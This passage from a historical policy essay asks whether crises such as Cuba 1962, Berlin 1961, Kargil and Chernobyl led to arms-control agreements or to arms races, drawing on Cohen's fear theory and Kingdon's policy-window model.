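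But they also report that Khrushchev refused to consider a limited ban until the late spring of 1963, about seven months after the fright Cohen describes. If fear had been enough to change his mind about underground tests, it should have done so in the winter, while it was fresh. The concession he made that winter was on inspections, and he later withdrew it.

The Soviet quarrel with China fits the timing better. The two communist powers were bitterly divided over doctrine and leadership, and China was determined to build its own bomb. In July 1963 a Chinese delegation led by Deng Xiaoping was attacking Soviet policy in talks that overlapped with the test ban negotiations. On 18 July the American envoy, Averell Harriman, told Washington he was forming a theory that Khrushchev, unable to get China to join the ban, would try to isolate it by signing up as many other countries as possible. The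 wife of the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, made a similar point to the American ambassador at a reception, saying the treaty would help call China to account when it first tested a bomb.

Kennedy also hoped that Moscow might join in action against China's nuclear programme, and he told Harriman to find out whether it would. He feared that there might be 15 to 25 nuclear powers by the 1970s. Khrushchev did not respond to the hints, and argued that China would become "more restrained" once it had nuclear weapons. He seems to have wanted to embarrass the Chinese rather than disarm them.

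Khrushchev's government also worried that West Germany might one day build a bomb or gain a share in a proposed NATO nuclear fleet. A test ban would put some political obstacles in its way. But by 1963 both this worry and public fear of fallout were several years old. They help explain why the Soviet Union wanted a ban and why the two sides could agree to ban open-air tests first, but not why Khrushchev acted that July.

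Kennedy and Macmillan had been writing to Khrushchev in secret, and in the spring he accepted their proposal to send senior envoys to Moscow. On 10 June, in a speech at American University in Washington, Kennedy called for an easing of the Cold War and announced that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as others did not. Khrushchev called it the "best speech by any president since Roosevelt". Goodby thinks the speech reassured Khrushchev, after the embarrassment over Dean's supposed offer, that Kennedy could speak for his own government.

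On 2 July, in East Berlin, Khrushchev announced that he would accept a ban in the three environments and dropped his earlier condition about underground tests. The envoys began work on 15 July and finished in ten days.

The quarrel with China and Kennedy's approach probably explain the final step. The crisis gave Kennedy a powerful reason to make that approach and so could have contributed to it, but it is hard to say how much. Burr and Montford's documents are all American, and show what Harriman and the CIA believed about Khrushchev's motives, not what he told his colleagues in the spring of 1963.

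### If there had been no crisis

A limited test ban would have had a fair chance within a few years even if Khrushchev had never sent missiles to Cuba. The Western draft of August 1962 would still have been available, Khrushchev would still have been quarrelling with China, and people everywhere would still have objected to fallout. The four nuclear powers carried out a record 178 tests in 1962, according to Kimball and Boese's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 40*.

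The chance to agree a test ban might not have lasted a few more years, though. Kennedy died in November 1963, and Khrushchev lost power in October 1964, the same month China exploded its first bomb. American officials had already worried about being trapped in a treaty while China ran a large test programme. The two sides also got no nearer to banning underground tests in 1964 and 1965, although Washington repeatedly reviewed its options. If the crisis brought the treaty forward by even a year or two, it may have decided whether there was a treaty at all.

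On this evidence, the crisis most likely hastened an agreement whose terms already existed. The case does not support the stronger claim that a near-disaster can create an agreement between rivals from nothing.

### What the treaty stopped

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain ended their atmospheric tests for good. France and China refused to sign. France held 50 atmospheric tests in the South Pacific, the last in 1974, and China held 23 between 1964 and 1980. Together they held 73 in the seventeen years after the treaty, while the other three powers had held 231 in the six years to 1958.

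Total testing did not decline in the same way. The Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026) reports more than 2,000 nuclear explosions in history, over half of them American. Even with a generous allowance for tests before 1953 and early underground tests, well over half of the total must have come after the treaty, nearly all of them underground.

This was partly what Kennedy had promised his generals. In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs of Staff had written that the United States needed "an energetic test program in all environments" to stay ahead in nuclear weapons. If the Chiefs had testified against the treaty, the Senate would almost certainly have rejected it. Kennedy tried to keep them from taking a formal position. A White House recording of 9 July, described in *John F. Kennedy Library releases 1963 Presidential Recording* (2007), shows he feared that they would come out against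 "even an atmospheric test ban" and that the news would leak while Harriman was in Moscow.

The Chiefs gave their support on 12 August, after the signing, and set four conditions:

- an "aggressive" programme of underground tests
- well-maintained weapons laboratories, to keep the technology advancing
- readiness to resume atmospheric tests if national security required it
- better means of detecting other countries' nuclear activities

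Carl Kaysen, a Kennedy aide who went to Moscow with Harriman, later called this a "high price". Meeting the third condition alone cost between $1.6 billion and $3 billion before Congress ended the programme in 1993. The money kept ships, aircraft, laboratories and staff ready for tests that never took place. The Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19.

Burr and Montford conclude that the treaty "facilitated superpower nuclear arms development by making underground nuclear tests a routine event". "Facilitated" may be slightly too strong, since both countries would presumably have kept developing weapons without a treaty, and underground tests cost more. But they are right that it did little to slow the arms race. McNamara even defended it to the West German chancellor, Konrad Adenauer, by arguing that it would leave the United States with technology "which the Soviets will never be able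 to obtain".

The ban also weakened the movement that had helped bring it about. Most opponents of nuclear testing had objected to the fallout, and once that stopped they had much less reason to protest. Kimball and Boese think this reduced the pressure on governments to agree to a complete ban.

Meanwhile, the technical obstacle to a complete ban was shrinking. In July 1965 the US disarmament agency reported that, with better instruments, three inspections a year would detect as much as seven would have in 1963. By then, Khrushchev's old offer would have met the Western standard, but it was no longer available. The Joint Chiefs now argued that secret Soviet tests could shift the military balance even with a few inspections. Negotiators did not finish a comprehensive treaty until 1996.

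The treaty improved public health, probably by a large amount. A 2001 study by two US government health agencies tentatively concluded that fallout from the tests of the 1950s may have caused more than 11,000 deaths in the United States. Nobody knows how many people the treaty saved, because that depends on how long the three powers would otherwise have kept testing in the open air. But they had tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962, and showed little sign of stopping on their own.

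The treaty did much less to keep other countries from acquiring nuclear weapons. China, India, Israel and Pakistan all acquired them later. But the treaty showed that the United States and the Soviet Union could negotiate a limit on their rivalry and keep to it. Later treaties built on that example, including the limits on long-range nuclear weapons that began in 1972, although it is hard to tell how many would have come about anyway.

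### Testing and arms limits in 2026

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which forbids all nuclear explosions, has 188 signatories. Kommersant's *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026) reports 179 ratifications. The treaty is still not in force because nine states that must ratify it, including the United States, have not. The largest nuclear powers have nevertheless observed a voluntary moratorium on testing since the 1990s, and the last American test was in 1992.

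That moratorium now looks less secure. In late 2025 President Donald Trump told the Pentagon to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Lewis and Stein (2025) pointed out in *A Return to Nuclear Testing* that the Department of Energy, not the Pentagon, is responsible for testing the weapons, and it was unclear whether Trump meant nuclear explosions or flights of the missiles that carry them. Russia threatened to resume testing as well. Trump accused Russia and China of already testing, which both deny (Lederer 2026, *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*). Experts quoted by Losey (2025) in *Experts* warned that if the United States resumed full tests, other countries would follow and use the chance to catch up. Eisenhower's scientific advisers made much the same case for a ban in 1958, judging that it would preserve an American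 lead.

The old dispute about underground tests has also returned. In 2026 the United States alleged that China had secretly carried out a very small nuclear explosion at its Lop Nur site in June 2020. The Arms Control Association calls the seismic data inconclusive, and notes that short-notice inspections, which might have settled the matter, will be available only once the 1996 treaty enters into force. In *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*, Trevithick (2026) reports that American researchers have set off ordinary explosives in a tunnel to learn how to recognise a muffled nuclear test, the possibility Latter's theory raised in 1959.

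Limits on the weapons themselves have fared worse. New START, signed in 2010, was the last treaty that capped American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. It allowed 18 on-site inspections a year, more than Khrushchev would have accepted, but Russia stopped them during its war in Ukraine (Straight Arrow News, *US-Russia treaty capping nuclear warheads lapses. What happens next?*). The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. These weapons are now under no treaty cap for the first time since 1972 (Federation of American Scientists, *The Aftermath*).

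President Vladimir Putin had offered to keep observing the limits informally for a year. Washington never formally replied, according to *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026). Days after the treaty expired, Russia's foreign minister said his country would keep to the limits as long as the United States did.

On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and China's president, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen, declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. The next day Trump cast doubt on whether the United States would reduce its own arsenal (Abdalla, 2026, *Trump invokes Yalta talks as he outlines vision*). The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) expressed scepticism about the promised dialogue. The same three countries, with Britain and France, have held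 formal talks on nuclear matters since 2010 without tangible results on arms control.

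## The view that crises feed rivalry, and what decides which way they go

People who think crises feed rivalry can point to two cases. The nuclear powers stopped testing in November 1958, before they signed the 1963 test ban treaty, but that moratorium collapsed in September 1961 during a crisis over Berlin. The other case began in October 1908, when Austria-Hungary annexed Bosnia. The following March, Germany pressed Russia, still weak after losing a war to Japan, into accepting the annexation. Russia then rearmed heavily. In July 1914 its ministers argued that earlier concessions had only encouraged Germany, and they refused to give way again. The Bosnian crisis ended without a war between the great powers, but it probably made the crisis of 1914 harder to settle.

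What leaders learn from a crisis also depends on which earlier crises they have in mind. In the view of the Cold War historian W. R. Smyser, quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Decade of Détente* (2013), Presidents Truman and Eisenhower had learned from Hitler that weakness tempts an aggressor, while Kennedy's circle had learned from 1914 that threats and mobilisations can get out of hand.

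### Berlin and the end of the test moratorium

By 1961 the testing moratorium had no formal basis. It had expired at the end of 1959, and Eisenhower then reserved the right to resume testing but did not do so. *Working with the Adversary* (McDonnell 2023), a study of early nuclear diplomacy, traces how the moratorium lost support in Washington. After discouraging seismic data in January 1959, officials began to doubt that they could police a permanent ban. In February 1959 Douglas Dillon of the State Department told a White House meeting that the Soviet Union would not sign acceptable terms and that American tactics would now aim to avoid the blame for failure.

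Suspicion of Soviet cheating also grew, without much evidence. In April 1961 US intelligence judged that the Soviet Union had probably not tested in secret, because exposure would do it too much political damage. A month later Robert Komer, on Kennedy's national security staff, wrote that the real military case for testing was the growing risk that the Soviets would cheat.

Kennedy was still observing the moratorium when he met Khrushchev in Vienna in June 1961. Khrushchev renewed his threat to cut off Western access to West Berlin and refused to allow more than three inspections a year. Kennedy called the meeting the "roughest thing in my life". Back in Washington, he told congressional leaders that the main question was how to break off the test ban talks "so that the Soviets would seem to be responsible". In July McNamara recommended preparing to test.

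The Soviet Union resumed testing first, announcing its decision on 30 August 1961 and exploding a bomb two days later. The United States followed on 15 September with underground tests, which it had prepared so hastily that they were of little scientific use. Kennedy waited until the spring of 1962 to test in the atmosphere. The two countries tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962, and Burr and Montford note that the return to testing added to the tension over Berlin.

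The Berlin crisis hit a test moratorium that was already weak. McDonnell calls it "terminally ill" even before the Vienna summit, and Khrushchev's generals wanted to test as much as Kennedy's did. But the moratorium had survived such pressures for more than two years, and it ended within three months of the summit. McDonnell argues that this happened because leaders' time horizons shrank. Eisenhower and Kennedy had accepted some military risk in the hope of a permanent ban. Once Kennedy stopped believing he could get one, he turned to the short-term problem of leaving the talks without being blamed. The explanation is convincing for Kennedy, whose own words support it, but harder to apply to Khrushchev because McDonnell relies mainly on American records.

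### Sputnik and the fear of falling behind

Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, sped up the arms race considerably, even though it carried no risk of war, unlike the Berlin crisis. The Soviet Union launched it on 4 October 1957. Kristensen and Norris (2009) explain in *U.S. and Soviet/Russian Intercontinental Ballistic Missiles, 1959-2008* that a country that could put a satellite into orbit would eventually be able to send a nuclear warhead anywhere. Three days after the launch, Moscow announced that it had tested a new hydrogen warhead, which would presumably fit on such a missile. Kristensen and Norris describe the American mood as near panic.

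The first American attempts to catch up made matters worse, because a Vanguard rocket carrying a satellite blew up on the launch pad. According to Allison, Eisenhower and Kennedy put more resources into two missiles already in development, the silo-based Minuteman and the submarine-launched Polaris. Many Americans believed in a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour. Day notes in *Of myths and missiles* that CIA analysts doubted the gap, but that definitive proof against it came only in late 1961, when a spy satellite showed that Siberia was not full of missiles. Until then, Air Force generals could always argue from the worst case.

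In 1957 Americans were afraid of falling behind, and that fear did not make them cautious. A leader who expects nuclear war within hours can reduce the danger by backing away, but one who fears inferiority will want to build more weapons. Cohen's theory concerns only the fear of imminent war, so it can be right about Khrushchev in 1962 without implying that frightening events generally calm a rivalry.

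Even Sputnik contributed a little to restraint. Burr and Montford record that it led Eisenhower to raise the standing of his science advisers, and that in 1958 the same advisers worked out much of the case for limiting nuclear tests.

### The Soviet build-up after Cuba

In October 1962 the United States could deliver about 5,100 nuclear weapons and the Soviet Union about 300, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. In the usual account, which the magazine gives, the Soviets were then "determined not to be humiliated again" and built as fast as they could, while the Americans stopped building and let them catch up. By 1970 the Soviet Union had more intercontinental missiles than the United States, although the Americans still had more warheads.

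The table gives two estimates of Soviet warheads. The first, from Norris and Cochran's *US - USSR/Russian Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces* (1997), covers only warheads on the long-range missiles, submarines and bombers meant for a war with the United States. The second covers all Soviet warheads and comes from *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-2009*, republished by CNDP, an Indian disarmament coalition.

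| End of year | Long-range warheads | All warheads |
|---|---|---|
| 1958 | 256 | 869 |
| 1960 | 386 | 1,605 |
| 1962 | 497 | 3,322 |
| 1964 | 782 | 5,221 |
| 1967 | 1,466 | 8,339 |
| 1970 | 2,327 | 11,643 |
| 1972 | 2,550 | 14,478 |

The Soviet Union's total warhead stockpile grew only slightly faster after the Cuban missile crisis than before it. It grew by about 870 warheads in 1961 and 850 in 1962, and then by between 900 and 1,000 a year until 1966. Growth in long-range warheads sped up more, from about 50 a year between 1959 and 1962 to about 135 a year over the next four years, and then to more than 400 in 1967.

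Much of the early growth in Soviet missile numbers came from decisions that the Soviet leadership had made before the crisis. The *National Intelligence Estimate* of September 1961, published by the Office of the Historian, already forecast that the numbers would climb once a smaller, second-generation missile was ready, probably in late 1962. The *National Intelligence Estimate* for October 1963 put the number of operational launchers at 105 to 120, out of about 220 finished or under construction. These were at 18 sites, and work on all 18 had begun before December 1961.

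The later surge is more plausibly connected to the Cuban missile crisis. It depended heavily on the UR-100, which RussianSpaceWeb's *UR-100 ballistic missile family* describes as the most numerous Soviet intercontinental missile of the Cold War. The Federation of American Scientists' *UR-100 / SS-11 SEGO* reports that the Soviet government approved the missile's development on 30 March 1963, five months after the crisis, and that test flights ran from April 1965 to October 1966. On that schedule, large numbers would have reached the forces at about the time of the 1967 jump.

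But the timing does not prove the motive. According to Missilery.info's *UR-100 strategic missile system with 8K84 missile*, Soviet designers created the UR-100, a missile suited to mass production, in answer to the American Minuteman. Norris and Cochran report that the first Minuteman went on alert on 27 October 1962, at the height of the crisis, and that the United States had 1,000 of them by April 1967. Soviet planners would have faced this force even if Khrushchev had never sent missiles to Cuba. The Minuteman had received extra resources because of Sputnik, so in that sense the Soviet launch of 1957 contributed to the Soviet build-up of the late 1960s.

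A third possible cause, largely unrelated to humiliation or the Minuteman, is the influence of the Soviet defence industry. According to the National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*, former Soviet officials told American interviewers that the industry, not the military high command, had played a key role in driving up weapons numbers. Andrew Marshall, the Pentagon official who sponsored the interviews, was not entirely persuaded.

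American intelligence on Soviet motives was poor. In 1964 the CIA saw no sign of a rapid increase and did not believe the Soviet Union meant to match the United States in numbers. The CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development* acknowledges that analysts struggled for most of the 1960s to understand the missile force's growth. The dates when construction began are better evidence than the analysts' guesses about Soviet intentions.

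Soviet weakness probably explains the missile build-up better than humiliation does. A CIA study written while Khrushchev was still in power attributed both his decision to put missiles in Cuba and his decision to remove them to a sense of strategic inferiority. That inferiority gave him a reason to build more missiles even without the crisis. The crisis made Soviet inferiority public and must have strengthened the argument for mass production, so it may well have affected how fast the force grew and how large it became. But it is unlikely to have caused the build-up.

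### Six crises compared

The table compares Berlin and Cuba with four other crises between nuclear powers. Its entries on fear and control follow Cohen for the crises he covers.

| Crisis | Fear at the top | Belief in control | Balance beforehand | Face-saving exit | The next five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berlin, 1961 | Disputed: Cohen finds no fear of imminent war in Khrushchev | Probably high, since he set the deadlines himself | US ahead about 10 to 1 in warheads | The Berlin Wall | Testing resumes; missiles sent to Cuba within a year; test ban in 1963 |
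| Cuba, 1962 | Strong on both sides | Partial | US ahead about 8 to 1 | Public pledge not to invade; secret promise on Turkey | Hotline and test ban; no new Soviet challenge over Berlin or Cuba; Soviet long-range warheads nearly triple |
| China and the Soviet Union, 1969 | Strong in Beijing | Partial, by inference | Soviets ahead about 200 to 1 | Border talks | No more Chinese attacks; more Soviet troops on the border; China's arsenal grows |
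| India and Pakistan, 1999 | None recorded for Pervez Musharraf, the army chief | Unclear | India stronger in conventional forces; both newly nuclear | Weak: Pakistan withdraws under US pressure | New crisis in 2001–02, then calmer relations |
| India and Pakistan, 2001–02 | Strong in Musharraf, by then president | Partial, by inference | As in 1999 | Promises to rein in militants | Secret talks; fewer deaths in Kashmir; both arsenals grow |
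| India and Pakistan, May 2025 | No reliable inside account | Unclear | India stronger in conventional forces; similar nuclear arsenals | Ceasefire that both present as a victory | Too early to tell |

In March 1969 Chinese troops ambushed a Soviet patrol on Zhenbao, a disputed island in the Ussuri River. Mao came to fear that the Soviets would retaliate with a nuclear strike. City residents dug tunnels, and the leadership left Beijing after he warned that "even one atomic bomb will kill many of us". When a plane carrying Soviet negotiators was due in October, China put its missile forces on their highest alert. Mao's deputy, Lin Biao, suspected that the plane was part of a surprise attack and demanded news of it every few minutes. Chinese forces remained on full alert for six months after the talks. Fear of a Soviet strike had made China more ready to fire nuclear missiles in October 1969,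 although its later conduct fits Cohen's view that this was a case of leaders learning caution from fear.

In 1999 Pakistani forces crossed into the Kargil district of Indian-held Kashmir. India killed hundreds of them and took the ground back. In December 2001 gunmen attacked the Indian parliament, and India and Pakistan mobilised for ten months. After militants killed some 30 people at an army camp near Jammu in May 2002, India threatened to invade, and Pakistan's president, Pervez Musharraf, responded with missile tests and nuclear threats. He later said he had hardly slept. Deaths in the Kashmir conflict had risen from 30 in 1988 to more than 4,500 in 2001, but then fell steadily and were almost back to the level of the 1980s by 2012.

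Cohen attributes the change to Musharraf's fear. He rejects the explanation that American pressure after the attacks of 11 September 2001 caused it, because Pakistan handed no militants over to India and later released many of those it had arrested. He admits that the pressure and the fear came at the same time. Part of his evidence for the fear is that Pakistani newspapers gave the crisis about eight times as much space in late May as they had given the attack on parliament, but this is stronger evidence of the public's fear than of Musharraf's. Cohen was more cautious in the abstract of an earlier paper, where he wrote only that fear "may" have moderated Musharraf's policy.

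The latest conflict began after gunmen killed 26 people at Pahalgam, in Indian-held Kashmir, on 22 April 2025. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. On 7 May India struck targets inside Pakistan, and for four days the two countries attacked each other with missiles, drones and aircraft, hitting air bases as well as border positions. Pakistan's military announced a meeting of the body that controls its nuclear weapons, and its defence minister then denied that one was planned. Pakistan may have made the announcement out of real alarm or to alarm others.

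After the ceasefire, the Indian prime minister, Narendra Modi, said that India would not tolerate "nuclear blackmail", and his government said it would treat future terrorist attacks as acts of war. India also kept the treaty that divides the waters of the Indus suspended. Pakistan announced a new rocket force that August. If leaders on both sides concluded that they can trade missile strikes and stop when they choose, Cohen's theory implies that they learned little caution from the fighting.

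### Fear, anger and defeat

At first sight, the table supports fear as the explanation for restraint. Khrushchev in 1962, Mao in 1969 and Musharraf in 2002 all feared imminent war, and none of them started another such crisis in the next five years. By contrast, Khrushchev moved from Berlin to Cuba within about a year, and Pakistan was in another crisis two and a half years after Kargil. However, Cohen judged both how frightened the leaders were and how they behaved afterwards. Khrushchev and Musharraf had also each failed once before the crisis that frightened them, so they may have become careful because they had failed twice. Mao is better evidence for Cohen's view because he stopped after one crisis. The two Pakistani crises are also hard to compare because in 1999 Musharraf was only army chief and Nawaz Sharif was prime minister.

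Anger ought to make people less cautious. The experiments that linked anger to risk-taking have only partly held up, but surveys after the September 2001 attacks also linked it to a wish for tougher policies. Cohen cites one of these surveys, by Skitka and colleagues, whose title includes "Anger Wants a Fight and Fear Wants 'Them' to Go Away". As the title suggests, frightened people may want to get rid of whatever frightens them, which is different from being cautious.

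As this would predict, India's threats in 2002 and its strikes in 2025 both followed attacks on civilians that enraged its public. An accident with no obvious culprit should provoke less anger than an attack. But a leader's anger doesn't reliably predict policy. Khrushchev's offer to stop testing in 1958 infuriated Eisenhower because it came just after a big series of Soviet tests and just before an American one. McDonnell records that Eisenhower agreed to a moratorium less than five months later.

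How a crisis ends seems to matter at least as much. Sputnik, a one-sided defeat for American prestige, was followed by a missile race, and Kargil, a one-sided military defeat for Pakistan, was followed by another crisis. In 1969 and 2002 the danger was much clearer than who had lost, and relations grew calmer. This distinction also accounts for Sputnik, which did not involve any fear of immediate war. It does little to explain Berlin in 1961, where the wall gave Khrushchev a way out and neither side plainly lost.

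A face-saving concession can soften a defeat only if other people know about it. Khrushchev obtained the removal of American missiles from Turkey, but Kennedy insisted on keeping this secret to protect himself at home. Khrushchev could publicly point only to the American pledge not to invade Cuba as a gain from his retreat.

### What the remedy costs each side

Fear and defeat may explain whether leaders want restraint, but not which limits they can agree on. McDonnell compares three early attempts at nuclear cooperation and concludes that such attempts succeed when neither side expects to lose ground to the other, when leaders think in years rather than weeks, and when cheating is hard to hide.

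One of the three attempts was Eisenhower's Open Skies proposal of July 1955, which would have let each superpower photograph the other's territory from the air. The Soviet Union, a far more secretive country, rejected it within two weeks. The successful case was an understanding reached between 1964 and 1966. The United States gave up the proposed NATO nuclear fleet that had worried Khrushchev's government, and in return the Soviet Union accepted American nuclear weapons on allied territory as long as Americans kept custody of them. Neither lost much, because the fleet would have added little to NATO's strength and the weapons were already there. China's first nuclear test, in October 1964, had also reminded both governments of a danger they shared. The understanding opened the way to the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which aims to stop the spread of nuclear weapons.

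The 1958 moratorium does not fit this explanation well. A halt favoured the United States, which was ahead in weapons design, and McDonnell finds it puzzling that the Soviet Union proposed one. The Soviet Union was, however, the first to break the moratorium.

The military advantage each government stood to lose explains much of why the missile crisis led to both restraint and a build-up. Neither the hotline nor the test ban required either government to give up much. A limit on long-range missiles in 1963 would have kept the Soviet Union in the weak position that had just forced it to back down, and no Soviet leader was likely to sign that. Such a limit became possible in 1972, after the Soviet Union had overtaken the United States in launchers. The agreement, SALT I, froze launcher numbers for five years. The Americans gave up little, because they had no new missile in production. Air &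 Space Forces Magazine quotes Henry Kissinger as writing, "For us the sacrifice was theoretical."

After October 1962 the Soviet leaders had good reason both to avoid another confrontation and to make sure they would not lose the next one. The same combination appears elsewhere in the table. China's stockpile doubled from 50 warheads in 1969 to 100 in 1971, on the figures that CNDP republished, while China left the Soviet border alone. Eleven years after Musharraf's sleepless nights, Kristensen and Norris (2013), in *Global nuclear weapons inventories, 1945–2013*, estimated that Pakistan had produced 100 to 120 warheads and India 90 to 110, and described the two countries as being in an arms race. In all three cases where fear seems to have made a leader more careful about confrontations, his country's arsenal kept growing.

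### The crises that left no record

None of the six crises led to nuclear war, so nobody can study what the leaders would have learned from one. This biases any lesson about fear drawn from these crises. Suppose that fear of imminent war makes four leaders in five back away and drives the fifth to strike first. Few historians might survive the fifth leader's war to study it. In the four cases that ended without war, fear would appear to produce caution every time.

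The problem is especially serious for Cohen, because his theory implies that leaders who feel they have lost control should be missing from the record of nuclear learning. He warns that a regime expecting to be overthrown would be the most likely to use nuclear weapons. Castro felt he had lost control in October 1962, but he did not control the warheads in Cuba. If a leader in his state of mind ever does control such weapons, the crisis may not add to that record.

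Survival is also weaker evidence about the danger than people tend to assume. If each of the six crises had carried a 10% chance of nuclear war, independently of the others, the chance of avoiding war in all six would have been about 53%. At 1% each, it would have been about 94%, so that outcome is less than twice as likely at the lower risk as at the higher one. It is evidence against an average risk as high as one in three, Kennedy's lower estimate for Cuba, because the chance of avoiding war in all six would then have been about 9%.

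People who look for precedents introduce another bias when they start from a famous agreement and work back to the shock before it. They find the Cuban missile crisis and the test ban that followed, but they miss the Berlin crisis, which led to more nuclear tests, and the Kargil conflict, which led to another crisis.

Conventional wars give a fuller record, because people survive them and can study the crises that led to them. The European powers got through crises over Morocco in 1905–06 and 1911, over Bosnia in 1908–09 and over the Balkans in 1912–13 without a general war. In the spring of 1914, a few months before the First World War began, an observer could have cited all four as evidence that great powers learn to pull back before a crisis leads to war.

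## The view that a shock works only where the ground was prepared

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 frightened both Kennedy and Khrushchev, but the hotline and the test ban they agreed to the following year came from proposals older than the crisis. In 1984 the political scientist John Kingdon published a theory that this is the normal pattern, in which a shock gives people the chance to pass proposals that others have already worked out. Mucciaroni's *The garbage can model and the study of the policy-making process* reports that Kingdon based the theory on interviews with more than 240 people involved in US federal policy, mostly on health and transport.

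### Problems, solutions and politics

Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) explain in *Multiple streams analysis* that Kingdon thought attention, solutions and political support develop separately and in any order. He rejected the view that a government notices a problem, then studies the options, then picks the best one.

Officials have time for only a few problems, and a disaster can push one to the top of the list overnight. Even a major disaster may not hold their attention for long, though, unless it confirms a worry "already in the back of people's minds". Solutions develop more slowly, as researchers, civil servants, congressional staff and lobbyists circulate proposals for years, often with some other problem in mind, and revise them until they look workable, affordable and acceptable to politicians. Political support depends on elections, the public mood and pressure from interest groups.

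A policy window is a short period in which a problem, a ready solution and political support coincide, so that large changes can pass. Somebody usually has to connect the three, and Kingdon called the people who do this policy entrepreneurs. They are politicians, officials or campaigners who keep a favourite proposal ready and wait for a problem to attach it to. Most windows close before anyone uses them, and others produce only part of what people promised. After the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled about 11 million gallons of oil off Alaska in 1989, Congress passed a new oil pollution law and the industry promised to fund research on cleaning up spills. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which investigated the larger spill of 2010, found that the industry had soon forgotten its promise.

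Cohen's theory is about what a frightened leader will stop doing, while Kingdon's is about what a government can pass once fear or something else has got its attention. If fear is the main cause of restraint, a worse scare should produce more restraint. If Kingdon is right, the result depends heavily on which proposals are already in circulation, so a huge scare can lead to nothing and a moderate one to a major reform. A frightened leader with no proposal to hand might still become more careful, but would have no agreement to sign. The two theories are compatible, and both may apply to 1962–63.

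### Five conditions for an international agreement

A comparison of past warning shots, written for people who work on AI policy, applies Kingdon's ideas to agreements between countries. It concludes that a disaster is most likely to lead to one under five conditions:

- an institution already exists that can draft a treaty and bring hostile governments together
- nobody can seriously dispute what caused the harm
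- the harm crosses borders
- governments' interests are aligned closely enough to overcome their rivalry
- a technical or legal remedy is ready to use

The comparison covers four main cases: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, the ozone hole and Covid-19. It uses them because they are well documented, often come up in discussions of AI, and differ in how much cooperation followed. The table adds the 2011 Fukushima accident. Some entries, especially those on interests, are matters of judgement.

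| Case | Institution | Clear cause | Harm across borders | Aligned interests | Ready remedy | International result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | IAEA | Yes | No | Little demand for a treaty | Mostly domestic | Voluntary safety reviews |
| Ozone hole, 1985 | UN Environment Programme | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Binding treaty in two years |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | IAEA | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Two binding treaties in five months |
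| Fukushima, 2011 | IAEA | Yes | Slight | Only partly | Yes | Non-binding plan |
| Covid-19, 2020 | World Health Organization | Disputed | Yes | Only partly | Only partly | Treaty agreed in 2025, without the United States |

The ozone case fits the argument best. Scientists had warned since 1974 that certain industrial chemicals could destroy the ozone layer, and for ten years the chemical industry successfully opposed regulation. By the time researchers reported a hole over Antarctica in 1985, the UN Environment Programme had set up a framework for negotiations and the chemical company DuPont had profitable substitutes. Governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol of 1987 to cut the chemicals.

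Covid-19 fits this view less well, because governments agreed a treaty despite disputing the disease's origin and competing for vaccines. The treaty took more than three years and left open how countries would share samples of dangerous pathogens. So the conditions are not strictly necessary, but they may affect how quickly governments agree and how much they agree to.

The comparison presents its conclusions only as a rough guide, and four cases cannot support much more than that. Five yes-or-no conditions can combine in 32 ways, and four cases can cover at most four of them. Chernobyl and the ozone hole met all five conditions, so neither helps identify which ones mattered. The most damaging evidence against the conclusions would be a disaster that met every condition and still led to nothing, but the comparison includes no such case.

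### Five months after Chernobyl

On 28 April 1986, two days after the explosion at Chernobyl, workers at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden detected abnormally high radiation. The Soviet government admitted the accident only after Sweden pressed it, and then played down its severity. It did not give a full account until 25 August, at a meeting with the IAEA. Neighbouring governments therefore lost time in which they could have warned people about contaminated food. No treaty had required the Soviet government to inform them of the accident.

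The IAEA could act quickly because it had already done much of the work. In 1984 and 1985 it had issued voluntary guidelines on emergency assistance and on sharing information about radiation that crosses borders. The Soviet Union was already a member, and would probably have been much warier of a conference called by Western governments. Other international bodies were less suitable because the Soviet Union did not belong to the OECD, a group of mostly Western economies, and could veto decisions in the UN Security Council.

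Member governments adopted both conventions at a special session in Vienna on 26 September, five months after the explosion. The notification convention needed the consent of only three states and took effect on 27 October. It now has 136 parties, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (Early Notification Convention)*.

Nobody knows how long the treaties would have taken without the IAEA. The nine years of negotiations on the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea are a weak comparison, because that treaty was far more complicated. The IAEA's existing guidelines are better evidence of its importance, because they gave governments something to start from.

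The notification convention requires a country to notify "forthwith" the IAEA and any states that may be affected if an accident has sent, or may send, significant radiation across a border. The country must then supply whatever it knows about the cause, the release, the weather, its own radiation measurements and the steps it has taken to protect people. It must also keep a contact point available at all times. The obligation covers reactors wherever they are, as well as fuel plants, waste sites and the transport of nuclear material.

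The *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (Centre for International Law, 1986) sets no deadline in hours and no radiation level at which the duty to report begins, so the country that had the accident has to judge whether it matters to anyone else. Governments "may" report accidents with nuclear weapons but need not. The convention sets no penalty for failing to report, and a country can refuse binding settlement of disputes and can leave the convention on a year's notice.

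The assistance convention is weaker still. A country can ask others for help after a nuclear accident, wherever it happened, and they must promptly say whether they can provide it, but they are not obliged to help. The IAEA passes on requests and helps coordinate the response.

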